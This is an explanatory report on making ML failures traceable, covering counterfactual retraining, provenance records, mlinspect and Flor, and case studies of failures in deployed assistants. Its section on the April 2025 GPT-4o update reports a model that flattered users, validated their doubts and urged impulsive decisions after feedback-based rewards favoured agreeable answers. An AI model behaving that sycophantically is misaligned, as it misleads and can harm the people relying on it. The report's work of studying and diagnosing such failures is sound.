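# Designing machine-learning models whose failures can be traced to their causes

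## What does it mean to debug a trained model?

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Developers of machine-learning models have borrowed the word from ordinary software for a superficially similar job, in which someone has to find out why a model gave a wrong answer and repair it. In this report, a failure is any behaviour that the developer did not intend and wants to remove, and tracing is the search for the data, training step or part of the model that caused it. Most tracing today is post hoc, which means that developers apply it to a finished model that was not designed for it. The alternative is to make tracing possible by design, through choices made before or during training.

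In ordinary software, the programmer looks for the cause of a failure by reasoning backward. *Why Programs Fail*, Andreas Zeller's textbook on debugging, describes how a defect in the code corrupts the state of the running program and how the corruption later surfaces as a failure. In the routine given in the chapter *Fixing the Defect*, the programmer starts from the wrong value, uses the source code to find the earlier values it could have come from, checks each of them, and repeats this until reaching the place where the corruption begins.

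A trained model has no such place in its code. Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, show why with a fictional developer, Alice, who trains a classifier to tell pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. A faulty script has labelled all five cars in her training data as animals, and the classifier duly takes a new car for an animal. Alice tries to work backward. Her model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a picture x by a number from a list θ, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

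h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

The wrong output depends on every number in θ, and every number in θ depends on every picture in the training set. Alice therefore can't rule out any number or picture by tracing the error backward through these two steps.

### How training sets a model's behaviour

The numbers in θ are the model's parameters. Alice's model has one for each feature; a large language model, the kind that writes text, has billions. Training sets them little by little. The model makes a prediction on some training examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction is. The gradient then lists, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training software moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

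θ_new = θ_old − η · gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it takes the next batch of examples and does it again, many thousands of times. Since each step can move every parameter, whatever one example contributed ends up smeared across the whole list, mixed with the contributions of all the others. A saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training is a checkpoint.

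A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer recomputes. It uses the last hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token.

Developers usually train such models in stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the updates make such answers more likely. Real pipelines have more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented language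 models, describes three stages for the base model alone: pretraining on a mix of 6 trillion tokens, then two shorter stages that draw on specialised pools of 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens. The stages that turn the base model into an assistant come after these three.

### Four steps, and four places to look

The developers of a hypothetical but plausible medical chatbot pretrain it on general text, fine-tune it on conversations written by doctors, and then use reinforcement learning to make its answers clearer. After fine-tuning, the chatbot states the right dose of a thyroid drug, 50 micrograms, but after reinforcement learning it states 50 milligrams, which is a thousand times too much.

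Debugging the chatbot takes four steps. The developers first observe the failure closely enough to know which questions trigger it and how often. They then trace the failure to its cause and fix that cause. Finally, they check that the chatbot now gives the right dose and that the fix broke nothing else, such as the doses it gives for other drugs.

The last step is easy to skip. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research, describes a similar loop and works through cases. In one, a model had to write queries in GraphQL, a language for requesting data, and got about 20% of them right. Better prompts raised that to 27%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples raised it to 50%, and mixing the same examples into about a million others, on general and technical tasks, raised it to 60%. Fine-tuning on narrow material can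 wipe out abilities the model had before, so the team then tested the model on unrelated tasks and reported no harm.

As for tracing, the cause of the wrong dose could lie in any of four places:

- In the data. A script that prepared the reference answers for the third stage turned every "µg" into "mg".
- In the training procedure. The reference answers are fine, but the scoring procedure compares only the number and ignores the unit, so nothing in the third stage holds the unit in place.
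- In a component, meaning a part of the model that one can examine, remove or change separately, such as a neuron or a layer. A group of neurons that used to respond differently to the two units now responds to both alike.
- In the serving software, which runs the finished model for its users. The model still produces "µg", and the program that puts the answer on the screen replaces the unfamiliar character with an "m".

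These causes can overlap. If a group of neurons has changed, some data or reward changed it, so a cause in a component usually has an earlier cause. Both explanations are then true, but one suggests editing the neurons and the other suggests correcting the data and retraining. Sometimes the problem starts in the component. Adebayo's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), lists bugs that include layers that stayed frozen during training and weights left at their initial values.

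The software around the model deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check language-model training from the data to the served model. Its builders report that it found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. In a silent case, the run continues without an error and the loss falls as it should, but the software trains or serves the wrong model. One check trains a model for one step with the learning rate set to zero, so that no parameter should change, then exports the model and compares its weights bit by bit with the originals. Any difference must come from the software that loads and converts the model.

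### Why tracing is hard without preparation

In the best-known account of this difficulty, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) argue that machine-learning systems accumulate more technical debt than other software. Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that building software quickly creates later. Machine-learning systems have more of it, they argue, because data shape the system's behaviour and so erode the boundaries that normally let a programmer change one part without affecting the others. They call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything." If the distribution of one input signal shifts, the weights on all the other signals may shift when the model retrains. Changes to learning settings, sampling methods or data selection can also have effects throughout the model.

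When a team drops a suspicious set of leaflets and retrains the chatbot, it also slightly changes the answers to thousands of questions on other topics. A team that changes the leaflets and the reward in the same week cannot tell which change mattered.

Sculley and colleagues add more mundane obstacles. Compilers can list which pieces of code depend on which, but comparable tools for data are rare. Strict reproducibility is hard to get when training involves random choices and many processors working in parallel. Much also depends on facts like their example of a feature that was logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September. If nobody wrote that down, it can't be recovered by inspecting the parameters. The paper reports experience rather than measurements, and it predates large language models; its typical system predicts something from a list of named input features. Still, entanglement seems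 unlikely to be milder in a model with billions of parameters and several training stages. For newer systems, Wen and colleagues cite a study of one production platform where diagnosing an escalated training failure took 34.7 hours on average, and where 89.9% of 428 failures in language-model training needed someone to read the logs by hand.

Adebayo comes at the problem from the other end, by asking what counts as a bug in the first place. His definition is a formula. A model f with parameters θ has a bug on an input x, whose correct output is y, when

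‖f_θ(x) − y‖ ≥ τ,

that is, when the distance between the model's output and the correct one reaches a tolerance τ that the user chooses. If a house is worth $100,000 and the user can live with an error of up to $10,000, a prediction of $50,000 is a bug. The formula looks only at the output. The cause, as the thesis points out, can be any component of the pipeline, and methods from traditional software have proved largely ineffective at finding it. What practitioners had instead, at least in 2022, were rules of thumb and retrospectives on individual bugs. The definition does need a correct answer to compare with, which a drug dose has and a bedside manner doesn't, and the thesis confines itself to supervised learning, where every training example carries a label. Reinforcement learning falls outside it, and so do ordinary software faults.

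Adebayo adopts an argument from the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording that a person understands a system if they can repair it when it breaks. Repair requires knowing what each part should do and how the parts connect. A radio mechanic can learn this from a circuit diagram, but neural networks have no equivalent. Training finds parameters that lower the loss, but nobody specifies what each neuron should do, so developers can't compare a neuron's actual behaviour with its intended behaviour. They have turned to post hoc explanations as a substitute, with disappointing results in Adebayo's experiments.

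Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, go further and write that in deep learning there is often "no definite connection between an error and its source". Taken literally, that seems too strong. The wrong dose has a cause, possibly several, but the developers have no way to trace it. Without one, debugging turns into patching by trial and error, according to *DebugLM* (2026), which proposes models that learn to name their data sources.

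### Correlates, causes and retraining

Trial and error tends to turn up correlates of a failure, which are things that appear together with it, rather than its causes. A cause is something without which the failure would not have happened.

Models can also rely on correlations that aren't causal. Adebayo describes a model that sorts X-rays of hands into age groups and relies, for one of the groups, on a tag that the hospital prints on the image. The tag was correlated with the age group in the training data but has nothing to do with bones. He proposes detecting such signals by comparing data from different places. If a tag correlates with pneumonia at 0.8 in one hospital's chest X-rays and at 0 in another's, a model that relies on it will do badly in the second hospital. Sculley and colleagues warn that when two signals are strongly correlated but only one is causal, many learning methods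 credit both equally or even pick the non-causal one.

Developers can make the same mistake about the model. The chatbot's wrong doses began after the third training stage, so that stage is an obvious suspect. But suppose the company installed new serving software on the day it released the new model. Either change could then have caused the failure, and collecting more wrong answers will not show which one did. To find out, developers can put the old software back and ask the new model the question again.

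The reference test for a suspected cause in the training itself is counterfactual retraining, in which developers train again without that cause and see whether the failure disappears. Let A(D, s) be the model that a training procedure A produces from data D with random seed s, the number that fixes the random choices. If A(D, s) gives the wrong dose and A(D \ S, s), trained without a set of examples S, gives the right one, then S made the difference in that run. Developers can test a training setting the same way, for example by restoring the old reward and changing nothing else. If the failure first appeared in the third stage, they can start from the checkpoint saved after the second, if they kept it.

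Removing examples also changes the order and number of those that remain, so the model might output the correct dose by chance. A careful team would repeat both runs with several seeds and also try removing a random set of the same size, to see whether that works just as well.

Failures are harder to trace when several training examples cause them jointly. When Alice corrects the label of one car and retrains, nothing changes. The classifier responds only when she switches the labels of several cars at once. Chakarov and colleagues compare this to an election that candidate A wins by 56 votes to 45. Switching one vote would leave A ahead, and reversing the result would take six, yet it would be odd to say that none of the 56 voters contributed. Similarly, if two leaflet collections both contain the wrong dose, removing either one may leave the chatbot exactly as wrong as before, so that test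 can't rule out the removed collection as a cause. Testing every combination is infeasible because the number of possible subsets doubles with each added example. Chakarov and colleagues instead imagine many alternative labellings of the training data and score each example by how often changing its label alone would change the outcome. They use shortcuts to avoid full retraining, and they built the tool for logistic regression and decision trees, which are tiny models by present standards.

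Pretraining a large model again for every suspected cause of a failure is too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result of retraining without doing it, such as influence functions.

In practice, developers often settle for something close to the test. Shbita and colleagues had a model that was bad at filling gaps in computer code, mostly because it got the indentation wrong. They found that its training examples cut the code at logical boundaries, so the missing middle pieces rarely contained any indentation to learn from. They made new examples with cuts at random positions and fine-tuned on those. The score for filling a single-line gap at the first attempt rose from 0.15 to 0.72, and for gaps of random extent from 0.015 to 0.56. The repair worked, but it is weaker evidence of the cause, because the low scores belong to the instruction-tuned version of the model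 and the high ones to the base version after the new fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the base version twice, once with the old cuts and once with the new, would have shown whether the cuts were responsible.

### What a design can provide

To make such tests practical, developers have to prepare for them, and a design can give them four abilities. The first is to record the data, settings, code and checkpoints that went into the model, so that the chatbot's developers can at least list what changed between the second stage and the third. The second is to replay a stretch of training and get the same result, so that if they deliberately change something, it is the only difference between the two runs. The third is to attribute an output, such as the high logit for "mg", to the examples or sources that contributed most to it. The fourth is to isolate components enough that the developers can remove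 one, or swap it for an older copy, without disturbing the rest.

A record alone doesn't show what caused a failure, and attribution may well identify something that is only correlated with it. Testing a suspected cause requires replay or isolation, so that we can remove it and check whether the dose is then correct.

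## How have developers traced failures in deployed models?

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the assistants ChatGPT and Claude, have published several accounts of failures in their own models. People discovered these failures by noticing that the answers had become worse or stranger. None of the failures set off an alarm, as a crash or a jump in the loss does during training. The developers then traced them, with varying success, to reward signals, training data and serving software.

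### Several changes at once in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

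OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in a thread on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The company's teams test many small adjustments independently and then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, among others. Each had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

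The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of two new signals gives the flattering answer 2 points more. With one new signal, the frank answer still wins by 3 − 2 = 1 point. With both, the flattering answer wins by 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 point, and training begins to favour flattery. A team that tests each signal separately will find nothing wrong with either. (OpenAI's real changes were of different kinds, and it has given no such figures.)

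In this example, removing either signal fixes the failure, whereas removing either of the two leaflet collections that contained the wrong dose changed nothing. To find causes that work only in combination, developers have to start from the combined model and leave out one change at a time. Three changes give eight possible combinations. A team that has tried the old model, each change alone and all three together has covered five of them, and the missing three are those with a single change left out. OpenAI doesn't report training any model with a single change left out. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", and on memory it says only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases and that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

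If a failure stops when developers restore the old version of a model, that is good evidence that the update caused it. But restoring the old version removes all of the update's changes at once, so developers can't tell from this alone which ones mattered.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem for several reasons. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts without live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. However, such tests partly measure thumbs-up clicks, which the update had also used as part of the model's training reward, so flattery could improve both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a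 decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, which would help it notice such a failure before launch but not identify the change that caused it.

### Failures in the software around Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. According to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the root causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first one appeared. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline entirely to bugs in the serving infrastructure.

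From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers configured for longer inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some users got a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The team deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached the last outside platform on 18 September.

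A separate mistake on 25 August affected servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Engineers found the faulty configuration and reversed it on 2 September.

The last bug took the most work to trace. The serving software picks each token of Claude's answer at random from the more likely candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later found that some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, so different operations could rank different tokens as most likely. In the 16-bit format Anthropic uses, for example, 0.4012 and 0.4008 round to the same number. On 26 August 2025, the engineers deployed a fix for this mismatch and removed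 the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

But for eight months the workaround had also been hiding the symptoms of a different bug without fixing it. This bug was in an operation that uses approximation to find the most likely tokens quickly, and it made the operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The engineers confirmed the bug with a reproducer, a short program that triggers a fault without the software normally around it. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. Only the hardware and its compiler differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that one of them caused the fault. The bug was hard to isolate because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and because the bug came and went depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools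 were on. Anthropic replaced the affected operation with an exact version.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5, and user reports about Opus 3 were consistent with it. Engineers investigated Sonnet 4 extensively but could not reproduce the bug there. They reversed the change on that model too, as a precaution, and nobody knows whether it had done any harm.

The company's evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the routing change, but nobody immediately connected the two. Although the engineers knew what they had changed, they had no clear way to match complaints to those changes.

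In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a new wave of complaints about Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. Each change reached different users on different dates, so together they again looked like a general decline.

One change deliberately reduced how long the model thought by default. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but the software kept deleting it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Two unrelated experiments hid this bug in the company's own tests, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm it.

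The remaining change was to the system prompt, which now told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and its remarks between actions to 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they removed the instruction on 20 April. This comes close to a counterfactual test, and it required no training because only the prompt changed. The evidence is still modest, because it comes from one evaluation without a stated margin of error, and Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

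### Goblins and the reward for being nerdy

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the odd habit the company's models developed of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to count those words as well. "Goblin" had become 175% more frequent since the launch and "gremlin" 52%, but the increases didn't look alarming at the time.

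Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses contained the word nearly 80 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

The personality's system prompt instructed the model to use playful language, which could explain some of this. To see whether training had also contributed, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal that stood out was the one designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, which scored answers containing the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

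Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just appeared more often in tasks with high rewards. It doesn't show whether the signal rewarded the word itself or something that came with it, such as a more playful style. This makes little difference to explaining how the word spread, because reinforcement learning makes a well-rewarded answer more likely as a whole, including words that didn't affect the reward. It matters more for fixing the problem, because if the signal rewarded playfulness, banning goblins might just lead to another tic. The researchers did also find excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Replacing the word in finished answers and scoring them again would have been an easy way to test this, but OpenAI doesn't mention trying it.

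The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without it. The researchers tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both. They concluded that the behavior had transferred to answers without the prompt. One likely route is that developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

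OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions by GPT-5.4 then fell, but retiring the personality would have reduced them even if the reward signal had not caused the habit, because most of them came from that personality. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had the Nerdy personality. It still used the words more than GPT-5.4, which fits the idea that the habit had entered the training data. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward signal for comparison.

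### Russian answers and mistranslated data

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that early checkpoints sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages, according to the system card, which describes its tests of the model. In one example, the model replied in Russian to an English message from someone drinking vodka at three in the morning.

The system card described the behaviour but did not name a cause in the data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) named one. Its method uses two additional models, one that turns a hidden state into a short English description and another that rebuilds the hidden state from that description. Training improves both until the rebuilt version resembles the original, on the theory that the description must then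 contain much of the information in the hidden state.

For the late-night message, the descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the drink was not the decisive cue. They found the same pattern in five conversations with five languages. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

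The model seemed to focus too much on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

The researchers described the faulty data before they found it, which counts in their favour because anyone who searches a huge training set for oddities will find some and can then invent a story around them. The descriptions often contain false details about the text, so the researchers put more trust in themes that recur over many tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the data corroborated their hypothesis. Anthropic's summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, goes further and says that the data caused the behaviour, but neither account includes a model trained without the faulty examples.

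Another finding in the system card shows why that comparison would be useful. An early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published safety experiment. The final model referred to them much less often, although Anthropic had done nothing to prevent it. A failure that stops after a fix may therefore have stopped for another reason.

### What the developers could and couldn't do

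The table compares the developers' reports with the four abilities a design can provide. Serving software involves no training, so replay there means running the same request or code again.

| Failure | Record | Replay | Attribute | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | List of the combined changes | None reported | Tentative, to several changes | Only the update as a whole |
| Claude's serving bugs, 2025 | Dated changes, not linked to complaints | Unreliable, until engineers had a reproducer | To specific software changes | Each change separately |
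| Claude Code, 2026 | Dated changes | Failed at first | To specific software and prompt changes | Down to lines of the prompt |
| Goblins | Training answers with their rewards | None reported | To one reward signal | The personality, but not the effect of its reward |
| Language switching | Searchable fine-tuning data | None reported | To one kind of faulty example | None reported |

The best-tested explanations all concern software and prompts, which engineers can change and rerun without altering the model's parameters. When developers suspected a cause in training, they established only a correlation and a plausible mechanism. None of them reports rerunning even a short part of training without the suspected cause.

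Failures were also easier to trace when they left something to count. A program can search millions of answers for "goblin" or Thai characters, and can detect that an answer is in Russian. Sycophancy has no such marker, which may partly explain why OpenAI's explanation of it is the vaguest of the five.

These cases probably make tracing look more successful than it is. Developers choose which investigations to publish, and a company has little reason to describe a search that found nothing. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Nobody outside the companies knows how many failures they investigated without success, so readers can't use these reports to estimate how often tracing works.

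Outsiders can rarely check the published explanations. OpenAI printed a command that runs Codex without the instruction against goblins, so users could see the symptom, but the reward signal and the training answers remain private. After the Claude Code postmortem, Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and quoted one person who appreciated the postmortem but remained distrustful. This distrust doesn't show that the explanation was wrong, but nobody can settle the question publicly without the company's logs and code. Researchers who deliberately plant a fault in a model avoid this problem because they know the cause before they start searching.

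## What does a training pipeline need to record?

A provenance record lists what went into a model, through which steps and in what order. It would let developers start from one bad answer and work backward to the model version, training steps and data behind it. That makes it more useful than a dated list of changes, like the one Anthropic's engineers had in August 2025, which doesn't connect a complaint to its cause.

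Kaestner's course slides on software engineering for AI, *Versioning, Provenance, and Reproducability*, list questions that developers may face after a complaint. They may need to find out which exact version of the model gave the answer, what input it received, which data and code produced that version, where the data came from, and whether other models played a part and, if so, which versions. To answer these questions about the chatbot with the wrong thyroid dose, developers would need to keep a fairly long list of records.

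| Item in the record | What the chatbot's developers can find out with it |
|---|---|
| Log of answers, each with its model version | When the wrong doses began, and in which version |
| Hash of every dataset version | Whether the data changed between a good model and a bad one |
| Identifier for every example | Which leaflet a piece of training text came from |
| Data order | What the model trained on just before the dose changed |
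| Code version, including libraries | Which version of a cleaning script ran |
| Settings | Whether someone changed the learning rate or the weight of a reward |
| Random seeds | How to repeat random choices, such as the shuffling of the data |
| Checkpoints | Between which two moments of training the dose went wrong |
| Optimiser state | How to continue from a checkpoint as the original run did |
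| Sampled answers, with their scores and the grader's version | What reinforcement learning rewarded |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, so two teams can compare hashes to check that they used the same dataset. If the hashes differ, the teams need both versions to see what changed. Kaestner describes several ways to keep old versions, including full copies, stored differences, and an append-only list of edits from which a program can rebuild any earlier state. Stored differences rarely help with models, so developers save each checkpoint whole.

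Software can easily lose identifiers when it prepares documents for training a language model. It typically filters the documents, turns the text into tokens and packs the tokens into sequences of equal length. Suppose each sequence holds 1,000 tokens, and a 900-token leaflet begins after the first 700 tokens of sequence 52. Its first 300 tokens go into sequence 52 and the other 600 into sequence 53. Unless the software records those positions, a developer who finds a wrong unit in sequence 53 can't look up the leaflet it came from.

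The pipeline needs to record the optimiser state because most training software adjusts each step using running averages of earlier gradients as well as the gradient of the current batch. A developer who restarts from a checkpoint without these averages will get different steps from the original ones. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a compact record that Jia and colleagues proposed. For each checkpoint, it holds the parameters, the indices of the data that led to them, and auxiliary information such as the optimiser state.

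For reinforcement learning, the pipeline needs to record the model's answers and their scores, because the model writes much of the training material during the run and it is lost if nobody saves it. OpenAI could connect its models' mentions of goblins to the reward for a nerdy personality because it still had answers to compare. The pipeline also needs to record the grader's version, since a later version might score the same answer differently.

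Developers often neglect the more ordinary entries, such as which libraries the code depends on. Pimentel and colleagues, whose 2019 study Kaestner cites, examined 1.4 million notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) on GitHub. Only 14% declared their library dependencies, and only 24% ran to the end without a problem.

### Walking back through a provenance graph

*PROV-DM*, from the web standards body W3C (the World Wide Web Consortium), is a general format that describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a checkpoint. An activity, such as a training run, uses some entities and produces others. An agent is whoever is responsible for an entity or an activity. Links between them form a graph, which also shows which entities derive from which. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing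 documents and data, W3C published the PROV documents in April 2013 and deliberately kept them neutral between fields, so the same vocabulary can be used in genomics, journalism or chatbot development.

Suppose this time the chatbot's fault comes from a filter. The data team wanted to remove garbled text, so version 12 of its script deletes every reference answer that contains a character outside the basic English set. The "µ" in "µg" is such a character, so the script deletes all reference answers with doses in "µg", and the third stage of training is left with doses only in milligrams. The table shows the relevant part of the graph, from the latest activity to the earliest.

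| Activity | Used | Produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a patient | Model M3, the question | The answer "50 milligrams" | Serving team |
| Reinforcement learning | Checkpoint M2, reference answers R2, grader G1 | Model M3 | Training team |
| Filtering, script version 12 | Reference answers R1 | Reference answers R2 | Data team |
| Writing reference answers | Drug leaflets | Reference answers R1 | Doctors |

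The developers start from the wrong answer, which came from M3. They put the question to M3 without the serving software and get the same wrong dose, so the serving software probably did not cause the error. M3 came from M2, R2 and G1. M2 gives the right dose, and G1 scores answers in either unit correctly when given a suitable reference answer. That leaves R2. The developers search it for "µg" and find nothing, but R1 has 340 answers that contain it, and the only activity between R1 and R2 is the filter.

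This is similar to how a programmer traces a corrupted value back through ordinary code. But every answer M3 gives, right or wrong, has the same training history in this graph, so the history alone can't show which part of it caused the error. The developers found the filter by testing M2 and comparing R1 with R2, which they could do because they had kept all three. The filter is only a suspected cause until they restore the missing answers, repeat the third stage and get the right dose.

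The graph also has one entity for a whole set of reference answers, so it doesn't show what happened to any single answer.

### Following rows with mlinspect

*Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2021) presents mlinspect, a library that follows individual rows of a table through data preparation. In the paper's example, a script prepares hospital records for a model that predicts which patients risk serious complications. The script joins a table of patients to a table of medical histories, keeps only certain counties, fills in missing values and turns text into numbers. Any of these steps can change an age group's share of the data without causing an error, a problem the researchers call a data distribution bug. The chatbot's filter similarly changes the share of answers in micrograms.

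A developer runs the ordinary script through mlinspect, which then works in four steps:

1. It intercepts calls to pandas and scikit-learn, two popular Python libraries for handling data, and adds each operation to a graph of the data's path.
2. It gives every row of the source tables an identifier.
3. It passes the identifiers on through each operation. If the operation keeps the rows in order, each output row simply takes over the identifier of the matching input row. Before a filter or a join, mlinspect adds a hidden column of identifiers, lets the operation run, reads the column and removes it. A row that combines patient 7 with medical history 3 gets both identifiers.
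4. It summarises the rows after each operation, for example by counting each age group, and warns the developer if the proportions have changed by more than a set threshold.

Rows can carry other labels in the same way. The hospital script drops the age-group column early on, but mlinspect keeps each row's age group as a label, so it can still count the groups after later steps.

When an operation merges duplicates, mlinspect records only one of the possible source rows, because tracking all of them would be too slow. This could mislead the chatbot's developers. If two leaflet collections contain the same wrong dose and the pipeline merges the copies, the record will identify only one collection. Removing that collection would leave the wrong dose from the other collection in the data.

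In *Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines*, Grafberger, Groth and colleagues (2022) measured the time mlinspect added to operations on tables of 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of rows. With a million rows, an optimised version took between 1.08 and 4.3 times as long as the same operations without mlinspect, and the more flexible version written in plain Python had about ten times as much overhead. In the lineage test, mlinspect stored only a small sample of rows with their identifiers, so a complete record would add more overhead. Even a fourfold slowdown may be tolerable, since training usually takes far longer than preparing the data.

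The team also asked six people with experience in data science or related fields to find bugs it had planted in two pipelines. All six succeeded within half an hour, and five said they would use the library again. But nobody attempted the tasks without mlinspect, the participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and each had just watched a demonstration with a similar bug. The participants estimated that their usual method, adding code by hand to count groups after every step, would have taken longer. One also noticed that mlinspect gives no warning when several operations each shrink a group by a little less than the threshold, even if the total change is large.

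The method depends on knowing what each operation does to the rows. The library skips custom operations that it doesn't recognise, and a pipeline for language models may well contain many of them. Such a pipeline could still use the same idea by giving each document an identifier and having a rule for every operation that splits or merges documents.

By 2024 the project had moved beyond recording. Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, describes a tool that automatically rewrites a pipeline to answer what-if questions. For the chatbot, such a tool might run the preparation with and without the filter.

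### Recording less and recomputing with Flor

Developers have to choose mlinspect's inspections before the script runs. This is awkward for training because a run can take weeks, and developers often learn which number they needed to log only after something has gone wrong. Flor, a system by Garcia and colleagues, lets them add the missing log statements afterwards, which *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (2023) calls hindsight logging.

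During training, Flor saves checkpoints in the background, and the developer logs only a few basics such as loss and accuracy. Later, the developer adds a log statement to the code, such as one that prints the probability of "mg" after every training step. Flor then loads a checkpoint, reruns the relevant part of training, and produces the log that the statement would have produced the first time, reusing stored results where it can.

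Suppose a run of 10,000 steps has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the model gives the right dose at step 6,000 and the wrong one at step 7,000. The developer needs to repeat only those 1,000 steps to see exactly when "mg" overtook "µg". If the developer wants the log for the whole run, ten machines can each repeat one 1,000-step segment from a different checkpoint and finish in roughly the time one segment takes.

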